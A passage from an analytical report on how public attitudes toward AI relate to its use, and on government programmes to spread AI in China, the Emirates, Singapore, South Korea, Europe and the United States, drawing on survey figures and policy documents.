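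The true effect of worry is probably smaller, because some of the difference must come from other things. Unworried Canadians may be younger, for example, or more likely to work in offices. But unworried people aren't necessarily enthusiastic, and a country of eager people might use AI more than a country of indifferent ones. Gallup's published figures don't allow the same calculation for excitement.

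### What could cause what

Enthusiasm could raise use, since people who expect a chatbot to be useful are more likely to try one. But use could also change attitudes. Among Americans, 45% of daily users place a lot of trust in the accuracy of AI's answers, compared with 26% of weekly users, 15% of those who use it less often and 8% of those who have never used it. People may learn to trust AI by using it, or those who already trust it may use it more. Pablo Diego-Rosell, who ran the study for Gallup, told Gault that the direction of the effect was "the biggest unanswered question".

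In both the United States and Canada, occasional AI users are more worried than people who have never tried it, so experience doesn't steadily calm people. A little experience may alert people to the dangers, or some occasional users may use AI only because their employers want them to. Experience also can't explain the difference between countries, since even American daily users (68%) are slightly more worried than the Dutch public as a whole (67%).

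Knowing more about AI seems to raise both hopes and fears. In Pew's 2025 survey, 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. But The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) quotes a Pew researcher who linked greater awareness to a stronger belief that AI will eliminate jobs.

Changes over time are a better test than a single survey, because they hold a country's income and language nearly constant. In the United States, attitudes and use have moved in opposite directions. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited, including, for the first time, a majority of adults under 30. The share expecting fewer jobs has risen by seven points in two years. Gallup reports that Americans' attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026 after improving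 for two years. The share of employees who use AI at work rose by eight points in the year to August 2026. Growing worry clearly didn't stop use from rising, though use might have risen faster if people had been happier about AI.

Japan seems to fit the view that enthusiasm leads to wider use better. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Gemini each gained 15.5 percentage points in share of users in a year, while trust in both also rose. However, AI models had also become much better in Japanese, which would increase both use and trust. Pew found that young people in Japan had grown more concerned about AI in recent years, so trusting an AI product is not the same as welcoming the technology.

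Trust in government could influence both attitudes and use. For example, someone who expects the government to punish misuse of medical records has more reason to let an AI system read them. According to Stanford HAI, 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average is 54%, and the share is 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore.

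These answers may reflect people's views of their government more than their views of AI, though. Many Americans distrust Washington on most subjects, and would presumably distrust it to regulate banks too. A direct test would be whether Singaporeans who distrust their government use AI less than other Singaporeans of the same age and occupation. If they use it just as much, trust in government probably isn't the reason for Singapore's lead.

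Trust in foreign governments may have more effect on which country's AI people use than on how much they use it. The News International reports that, across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union.

Recent economic growth is another possible common cause. Older Singaporeans have seen new technology arrive as incomes rose rapidly, and may reasonably expect more of the same. Growth also pays for the schools, phones and networks that people need to use AI. But South Korea suggests that growth can't be the full explanation. It has also grown very fast, and its people are among the least likely to be mainly concerned about AI, yet in Pew's 2026 survey they were also tied for the most likely to expect job losses and were the most likely (54%) to expect a wider gap between rich and poor. AI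 use in South Korea still had one of the fastest rises in the world.

The evidence is consistent with a small effect of enthusiasm on use in rich countries, but it doesn't establish one. Surveys that recorded the same people's attitudes one year and their AI use the next would provide much better evidence, particularly if they began with people who had not yet tried AI.

### Why worried people still use AI

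Many people who worry about AI are worried for others. In the Western countries that YouGov surveyed, between 45% and 66% of people expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but 67% to 80% of workers were not worried about their own current job. A British participant in Gallup's test interviews said they feared less for themselves than for people starting their careers.

People can rationally use a technology they would prefer society not to have. An accountant who thinks AI will eliminate half of all accounting jobs can't prevent that by refusing to use it, and learning to use it well may help her keep her own job. Worry could therefore increase use. Ipsos found that younger people, usually early adopters of technology, were more nervous and less excited about AI than older people. American graduates jeered speakers who praised it. But 62% of workers across the 32 countries said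 AI had saved them time at work in the past year.

### Where opposition has more power

Individuals can start using a chatbot without anyone's permission, but schools, hospitals and data centre developers have to answer to people who may object. Public opinion is therefore likely to affect institutional use and data centre construction more than private use. The school bans in New York and Los Angeles are an example of its effect on institutions.

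Public distrust is also greater for uses where mistakes do more harm. In a YouGov poll cited by the Economics Observatory, only 15% of Americans trusted AI in financial services, while 48% had little or no trust in it. In leisure and entertainment, trust and distrust were evenly balanced. A bank or hospital that ignored this distrust could lose customers or face complaints, so its managers have reason to limit AI to work the public never sees, such as sorting invoices. This caution could reduce how deeply services use AI where errors matter most, with almost no effect on how many people use it.

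Data centres are even easier to oppose, because they stand in one place and need land, electricity and the consent of officials. American senators, including Bernie Sanders, Edward Markey and Elizabeth Warren, have pushed for a moratorium on building them. A county that refuses a data centre avoids the noise and the strain on the grid, and its residents can still use AI that runs in another state. If most places refused, computing power would become scarce, and AI companies would have to raise prices, limit use or build abroad.

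A national moratorium in the United States would therefore also affect users in other countries, since people in Ireland and Singapore rely largely on American companies' models. It could also slow the experiments that AI researchers need for the next breakthrough. American opposition might then limit AI use in other countries more than public opinion there does.

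## What governments have done to spread AI, and what it achieved

Public opposition can slow AI's spread through schools, hospitals and data centres, but governments can try to speed it up. China's government has announced the most sweeping attempt. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, published its opinions on "AI Plus", a policy for putting AI into almost every part of the economy and public life by 2035. Such opinions are instructions to ministries and local governments, which work out most of the details.

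### What the AI Plus targets measure

The State Council chose six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods (including work, schools and health care), governance, and global cooperation. Its headline targets cover only new-generation smart terminals and intelligent agents, whose "penetration rate" is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart terminals are devices with AI built in, such as phones, computers, cars, robots and home appliances. Agents are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

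The State Council never specified what the 70% in its first target is a percentage of, and the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, notes that it gave no guidance on how to measure penetration. Many reports have treated the targets as shares of the population. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*, for example, explained the first target as AI becoming a daily necessity for over 70% of people in China, which the State Council did not promise.

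Whether China is close to its 70% target depends on how the target is measured. More than 100 million smart devices, including AI phones and computers, shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Buyers in China purchase roughly 160 million phones and computers every six months. If the target refers to new devices, China may already be close to 70%, though the 100 million could include exports and other kinds of device. If it refers to the share of people who own an AI device, China would need nearly a billion owners, which would take about five years at 200 million devices a year, even if nobody bought a second one. Under either definition, a phone counts even if its owner never uses the AI features.

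### How a target reaches a factory

The policy's vagueness may not matter much to the officials who must act on it. *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, by Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the process as a "call-and-response". The leadership declares a technology a priority, and ministries, local officials and companies respond with their own projects. Officials who act visibly can expect better performance ratings and faster promotion. After China's national AI plan of 2017, one development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into a fund for AI companies, and a police district in Beijing bought software for tracking people on camera.

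Ministries have responded to AI Plus with plans for particular industries. In January 2026, eight of them issued *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) from MIIT, the industry ministry. The plan's targets for 2027 are 1,000 industrial agents, 500 typical uses that other firms can copy, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 1,000 model enterprises. A plan for the software industry followed in October. It aims to put AI development platforms into more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

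The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities for 2026 to 2030, gives these plans more weight. It mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, as the economist Martin Chorzempa points out in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments.

Provinces and cities then write their own versions. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government, which governs about 32 million people, issued *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) in July. One of its 13 indicators repeats the national 90% target but leaves the 2025 level blank, so nobody will be able to calculate progress. The city also labels that target "expected" rather than "binding". The only two binding indicators concern content: no more than 5% of training data may contain illegal information, and at least 90% of what models generate must pass inspection. Chongqing's officials therefore have a firmer duty to control what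 AI produces than to get people to use it.

Some of the money reaches firms as "compute vouchers", which cover part of the cost of renting computing power. The manufacturing plan encourages local governments to offer these along with vouchers for AI models, and Chongqing is considering vouchers for tokens, the small units of text that many AI companies charge for. Cities also invest directly. Liuzhou put 200 million yuan (about $28 million) into the robot maker UBTECH to bring the company's robots into local car supply chains, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

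State-owned firms can act as first customers for AI. A state-owned mine, for example, can try an unproven system that a private mine would avoid. In February 2026 the head of the agency that supervises China's largest state-owned firms told them to supply computing power and find uses for AI in their main businesses, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026). Other firms can use more than 30 national pilot bases, where they test AI on real industrial problems and turn what works into standards, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). One base, in Jinan, plans 20 demonstrations of AI in industrial software.

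The cheapest way for governments to spread AI is to permit its use. In the DigiChina forum, the legal scholar Angela Zhang describes how Chinese regulators opened zones for testing driverless cars and gradually wrote rules on liability and insurance. Robotaxis now operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, she writes, compared with six in the United States, where companies began experimenting years earlier. This is only one technology, but the rules address a kind of delay that a better model can't remove, because improving how a car drives doesn't settle who pays after a crash.

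### The case for expecting it to work

Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, thinks China's leaders take AI as seriously as American laboratories do, but want it mainly to strengthen industries and services the country already has. The American laboratories are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do any mental task a person can. In a June 2026 Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?*, Chan called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He had told Congress much the same in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026).

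Chan's most specific argument is about robots. China has the largest manufacturing industry in the world and the most complete supply chain for robot parts, so it can put many robots to work quickly. Those robots produce data, which engineers use to train better robots, which more factories then buy. If he is right, diffusion would itself improve capabilities, and a country that started behind could end up ahead in robotics. He expects the United States to stay ahead in software, partly because American businesses are used to paying for it.

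China's earlier campaigns give some support to the optimists. Sheehan followed the 2015 "Internet Plus" policy, on which AI Plus is modelled, and the 2017 AI plan. He believes both sped up their industries, but adds that nobody can fully separate a policy's effect from growth already under way. The United States Studies Centre judges that Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, largely succeeded in electric vehicles, railways and renewable energy, but had more mixed results in aircraft and chips. However, a car maker can succeed by building a better car, whereas AI Plus depends on many thousands of ordinary firms changing how they work.

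The manufacturing plan does include measures that Ding's theory supports. The ministries want to set common technical standards and build up service companies that "understand AI and know industry". Such companies resemble the engineers Ding describes, who adapt a general-purpose technology to each trade.

### China's record with earlier digital technology

Ding (2024) argued in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. He accepted that mobile payments and high-speed rail had spread very fast, but considered them exceptions.

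| Ding's evidence | China compared with the United States |
|---|---|
| Access to and use of digital technology, in a United Nations agency's index | 83rd in the world, 67 places lower |
| Firms using cloud computing, 2018 | Less than half the American rate of over 85% |
| People who work as AI specialists | Less than half as many |
| AI papers written jointly by universities and companies, 2015–2019 | Less than half as many |

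Ding also cited a 2020 report that fewer than one in ten small and medium-sized Chinese firms had begun to use data-based predictions. He thought the state was part of the problem, because its censorship and its rules on storing data inside the country made foreign cloud services harder to use, and because large state-owned firms were reluctant to give their data to an outside supplier.

Most of these figures are from 2020 or earlier, before Chinese companies had strong open-weight models to offer. But the gap in cloud computing has lasted. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant who also wrote for the DigiChina forum, put China's rate of cloud use at about 28% in early 2026, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Her measure may differ from Ding's, but both put China at less than half the American level. Firms that avoid the cloud can still run an AI model on their own servers, as hundreds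 of Chinese hospitals did with DeepSeek's, but they have to maintain it themselves, and their scarce chips sit idle when nobody is using the model.

A lack of money may be a bigger obstacle than in earlier campaigns. Sheehan, writing soon after the State Council's announcement, noted that Chinese government revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, largely because local governments were earning less from land sales. Private investment in Chinese AI companies had dropped from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. But he added that the cities most likely to lead, such as Beijing and Shenzhen, are better off than the rest. Financing has also recovered somewhat. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the forum, reported that some major banks aimed to increase loans to innovative firms by about 30% and that several AI companies had listed their shares.

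### What China's figures for 2026 show

Official figures could in principle settle whether AI Plus is working, but they disagree widely.

| Source of the figure | Reported | What it covers | Using AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market research firm IDC, cited by the planning agency | August 2025 | Industrial firms | 47.5, up from 9.6 in 2024 |
| Industry ministry | March 2026 | Larger manufacturers | Over 30 |
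| Industry ministry | December 2026 | Larger manufacturers | Over 30 |
| Planning agency | December 2026 | "Key industries" | Over 80 |

The last two figures appeared within days of each other. Both could be true, since the planning agency may count a whole industry or a large company as soon as one part of it uses AI. But Xinhua's account doesn't define penetration or list the key industries, so the 80% can't be compared with anything else.

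On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the rise from 9.6% to 47.5% requires a speed of about 2.1 per year, more than three times the fastest rate among American firms in 2026. A change in the definition or in the firms surveyed is more likely than a real rise of that size. AI Plus also can't have caused the rise. China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026) notes that the planning agency cited the 47.5% figure on 29 August 2025, three days after the State Council published the policy.

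The ministry's figure for manufacturers has a clearer meaning because it covers firms "above designated size", which in China means annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million). Caixin Global's *China accelerates AI push as industry surpasses 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reported it as over 30% in March. People's Daily Online's *AI applications gain momentum as China advances intelligent internet development* (2026) gave the same figure in July, as did Global Times in December. The ministry would presumably have announced it if the rate had passed 40%, so the rise over those nine months was probably less than ten percentage points. Growth may have been healthy, but these figures don't show that it accelerated.

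These are also the firms that find adoption easiest. In an interview from early 2026, partly reproduced in the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding suggested looking at whether a country can get new technology to small businesses in an inland province such as Qinghai. None of the official figures covers such businesses separately.

There is even less evidence on results. A court in Shenzhen said its judges processed 50% more cases in 2025, partly with the help of an AI tool, according to Manila Bulletin's *The rapid embrace of AI in China* (2026). The court didn't say how much of the increase was due to the tool. A comparison with similar courts that lacked the tool would help in judging its effect, as would the share of judgments that higher courts later overturned. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the German research institute MERICS, Arcesati suggests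 judging the whole policy by output per worker in each industry instead of by the number of robots. That measure is closer to what China needs to improve. By one estimate that Ding quotes, China's annual growth in total factor productivity fell from 2.8% in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after.

### Training and government use in the Emirates and Singapore

The two countries at the top of Microsoft's ranking have relied more on training people and on using AI in government. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Since autumn 2025, its public schools have taught AI as a subject from kindergarten to the final year. Dubai runs a programme to teach a million people to write good prompts. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, set aside 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) for 2025 to 2027 to create what it calls an AI-native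 government, with more than 200 AI applications. That is almost $300 a year for each of its roughly four million residents, although the money also pays for cloud computing and other digital work.

Singapore has committed far less to AI itself, a little over 1 billion Singapore dollars over five years from 2024, or about US$25 per resident a year. But it has been investing in digital services for much longer, with a national digital identity since 2003 and a "Smart Nation" programme since 2014. In 2024 it gave every citizen aged 40 or over a credit of 4,000 Singapore dollars for approved training courses, including some on AI. Government engineers also built a chatbot for civil servants called Pair, which let them use AI for official work without putting documents into a public chatbot.

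AI use among Singapore's small and medium-sized firms rose quickly, from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024, according to official figures. But nearly 60% of working-age people used AI in early 2025, so individual use had evidently not led most of these firms to adopt it.

The age limit for Singapore's training credit would allow a good test of its effect. People aged 39 and 41 are very similar, but in 2024 only the older group received the money. If 41-year-olds later used AI noticeably more at work than 39-year-olds, the credit would be the likely reason.

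### South Korea's law and Europe's strategy

South Korea has combined a large budget with a law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The act gives the government a legal basis for supporting data centres, training and AI use in small firms. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and to manage risks in sensitive fields such as health care. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so it is too early to tell from the act whether clear rules make cautious institutions more willing to use AI.

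The South Korean government proposed spending 10.1 trillion won on AI in 2026 (about $7 billion, or $135 per person), three times as much as the year before. Only about a quarter of this was for putting AI into industry, daily life and public services. Most of the rest was for training specialists and building infrastructure. The government is also backing Korean companies that develop their own large models.

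Use in South Korea then rose quickly, but the timing makes it hard to credit the budget. Microsoft's figures imply growth of about 1.4 percentage points a month between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when ministries had barely begun to spend the money. Growth slowed to about 1.2 points a month between the first and second quarters. Much of the spending, particularly on infrastructure, may take years to have an effect.

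The European Commission published its Apply AI strategy in October 2025. It covers public services and ten industries, from health care to farming. The Commission wants organisations to consider AI whenever they have a problem to solve. A network of local advice centres, which already helped small firms with digital technology, is to concentrate on AI. The Commission said it would mobilise about €1 billion from existing programmes, or a little over €2 per person, though national governments have their own budgets.

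Nobody can yet say whether the strategy has worked. The share of European firms using AI rose sharply in 2025, but Eurostat collected those answers before the strategy existed. Its 2026 figures will be the first that could show any effect, though one year of data will be hard to interpret. The European Union is better placed than China to measure whether adoption is speeding up, because Eurostat asks firms in every member state the same questions each year.

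### Private leadership in the United States

American technology companies do most of what governments elsewhere are trying to do. Chan mentions estimates that spending on new data centres and computing in the United States will reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027. R. David Edelman, on the same podcast, thinks it highly likely that the largest American technology companies have more cash available for AI than the Chinese state can marshal. These companies also have a strong motive to find customers, because they can't recover their spending otherwise.

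Federal policy on adoption is more limited. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 identified slow adoption as a bottleneck. Chorzempa describes its approach as mainly removing barriers through deregulation, while the Chinese state takes a more active role. The government also negotiated large discounts for its own agencies. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered them a year's access to their chatbots for $1. Agencies' use of AI was already growing. Congress's audit office reported 282 generative AI applications at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 in 2023.

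Ding welcomed the administration's attention to adoption but compared it to treating a sprained ankle while the patient is bleeding to death. He thinks its policies overall have done far more to damage than to improve the country's ability to spread AI over the coming decades. Short-run figures can't test that judgement. American firms adopted AI faster in 2026 than in 2025, but good universities and a large supply of engineers take decades to build up and would also take years to decline.

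### How much credit the state can take

If government programmes were the main cause of wider AI use, use should grow more in countries with bigger programmes. The table compares the programmes with the change in Microsoft's AI user share from the first half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026.

| Country | Main instruments | Public money | Rise in AI user share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Law, infrastructure, domestic models | About $135 per person in 2026 | 14.7 |
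| United Arab Emirates | Schools, training, AI in government | Almost $300 per person a year in Abu Dhabi, for all digital work | 13.9 |
| France | EU strategy and national policy | About €2 per person from the EU | 8.7 |
| United States | Deregulation, discounts for agencies | Little specifically for adoption | 6.7 |
| Germany | EU strategy and national policy | About €2 per person from the EU | 5.8 |
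| Singapore | Training credits, tools for civil servants, grants | About $25 per person a year | 5.7 |

The two biggest spenders had the largest increases, which fits the idea that programmes help. But the rise was larger in the United States than in Singapore, whose policy is much more deliberate. This could be because Singapore had fewer people left to persuade. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% allows for that and still gives Singapore a lower speed than the United States (0.21 per year compared with 0.29), though a ceiling of 75% for Singapore would reverse the order. France and Germany share the European strategy, but AI use rose faster in France.

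Levels of adoption are no easier to attribute to government programmes. Adoption in both the Emirates and Singapore was close to 60% in the first half of 2025, before Emirati schools began to teach AI and when Abu Dhabi's strategy was only months old, so recent programmes can't have created that lead. Both countries are rich, small and urban, and most people there already used online government services. Their governments can reach nearly everyone through a few agencies, which is much harder in a country the size of Germany.

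One comparison does allow for some effect of policy. Like the Emirates, Qatar is a small, rich Gulf state with a large migrant workforce, but Microsoft put its AI user share at about 38% in the second half of 2025, compared with 64% for the Emirates. Income and size can't explain a gap that large. The Emirates' longer and more energetic promotion of AI could explain part of it, as could Dubai's role as a centre for international business and errors in Microsoft's estimates for phones.

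Chatbot use was much higher in the Danish workplaces described earlier when employers encouraged it, which is the most direct evidence that encouragement works. Governments are large employers, so they could probably raise use among their own staff in the same way. But they have much less influence over private firms than managers have over their staff, and wider use had not changed pay or hours in Denmark.

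Governments could learn more at little cost by using lotteries to award compute vouchers when more firms apply than a city can fund. The city could then compare the winners' output with the losers' two years later. Chongqing plans an interim evaluation of its programme, and a lottery would make the results much more informative.

### The risks of waste and weaker tools

Subsidies often pay people for what they would have done anyway. Suppose a city gives 100 firms vouchers worth $10,000 each, and 80 of them would have bought AI services without help. The city has spent $1 million to gain 20 adopters, or $50,000 for each one. The share of firms that would have bought AI services anyway is likely to be high when adoption is growing quickly, as it is now. Supporting small firms that lack the staff to set up AI is probably better value than supporting large ones.

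Targets can also lead officials to build the wrong things. Schaefer describes how Chinese local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional and national targets, often with little regard for demand or local grid capacity. The new Five-Year Plan gives the central government more control over where data centres are built. Ministries could similarly meet the manufacturing plan's target of 1,000 agents with agents that hardly anyone uses. Zhu Keli, an economist quoted by Xinhua, warned against adopting AI in education, health care and public administration just to follow the trend. Sheehan, though, thinks a lot of waste can be worth it if the technology proves useful enough, as he believes it was with the internet.

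A government that tells people which AI tools to use may choose badly. Suppose a rule increases the amount of work done with AI by half but limits people to an approved model. Output rises only if that model provides more than two thirds of the benefit of the one they would have chosen. A model some months behind the best probably meets that threshold easily for drafting letters, but it may not for long tasks, where errors accumulate. If a job has 50 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of jobs without an error, while one that is right 97% of the time finishes 22%.

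China has the most reason to worry about this, because its government wants domestic firms to supply both the chips and the models. Chan doubts that Huawei's chips will ever match Nvidia's chip for chip, although linking many of them together can partly make up the difference. The European Commission also encourages public bodies to buy European AI, and South Korea's support for domestic models could create similar pressure. These governments reasonably worry about depending on foreign suppliers. They could limit the drawbacks of favoring local suppliers by specifying what a system must do and letting offices switch when a better one appears. Open weights make switching easier.

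If AI Plus succeeds, it would bring a different problem. Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that it could bring both huge growth and more social unrest. Sheehan notes that taxi drivers in Wuhan have already protested against robotaxis, and the State Council's opinions include a passage on assessing the risks to employment. People may blame a private company when it replaces its staff with AI, but the government will find it harder to avoid the blame when it has told every industry to adopt AI and promoted the officials who did it fastest.
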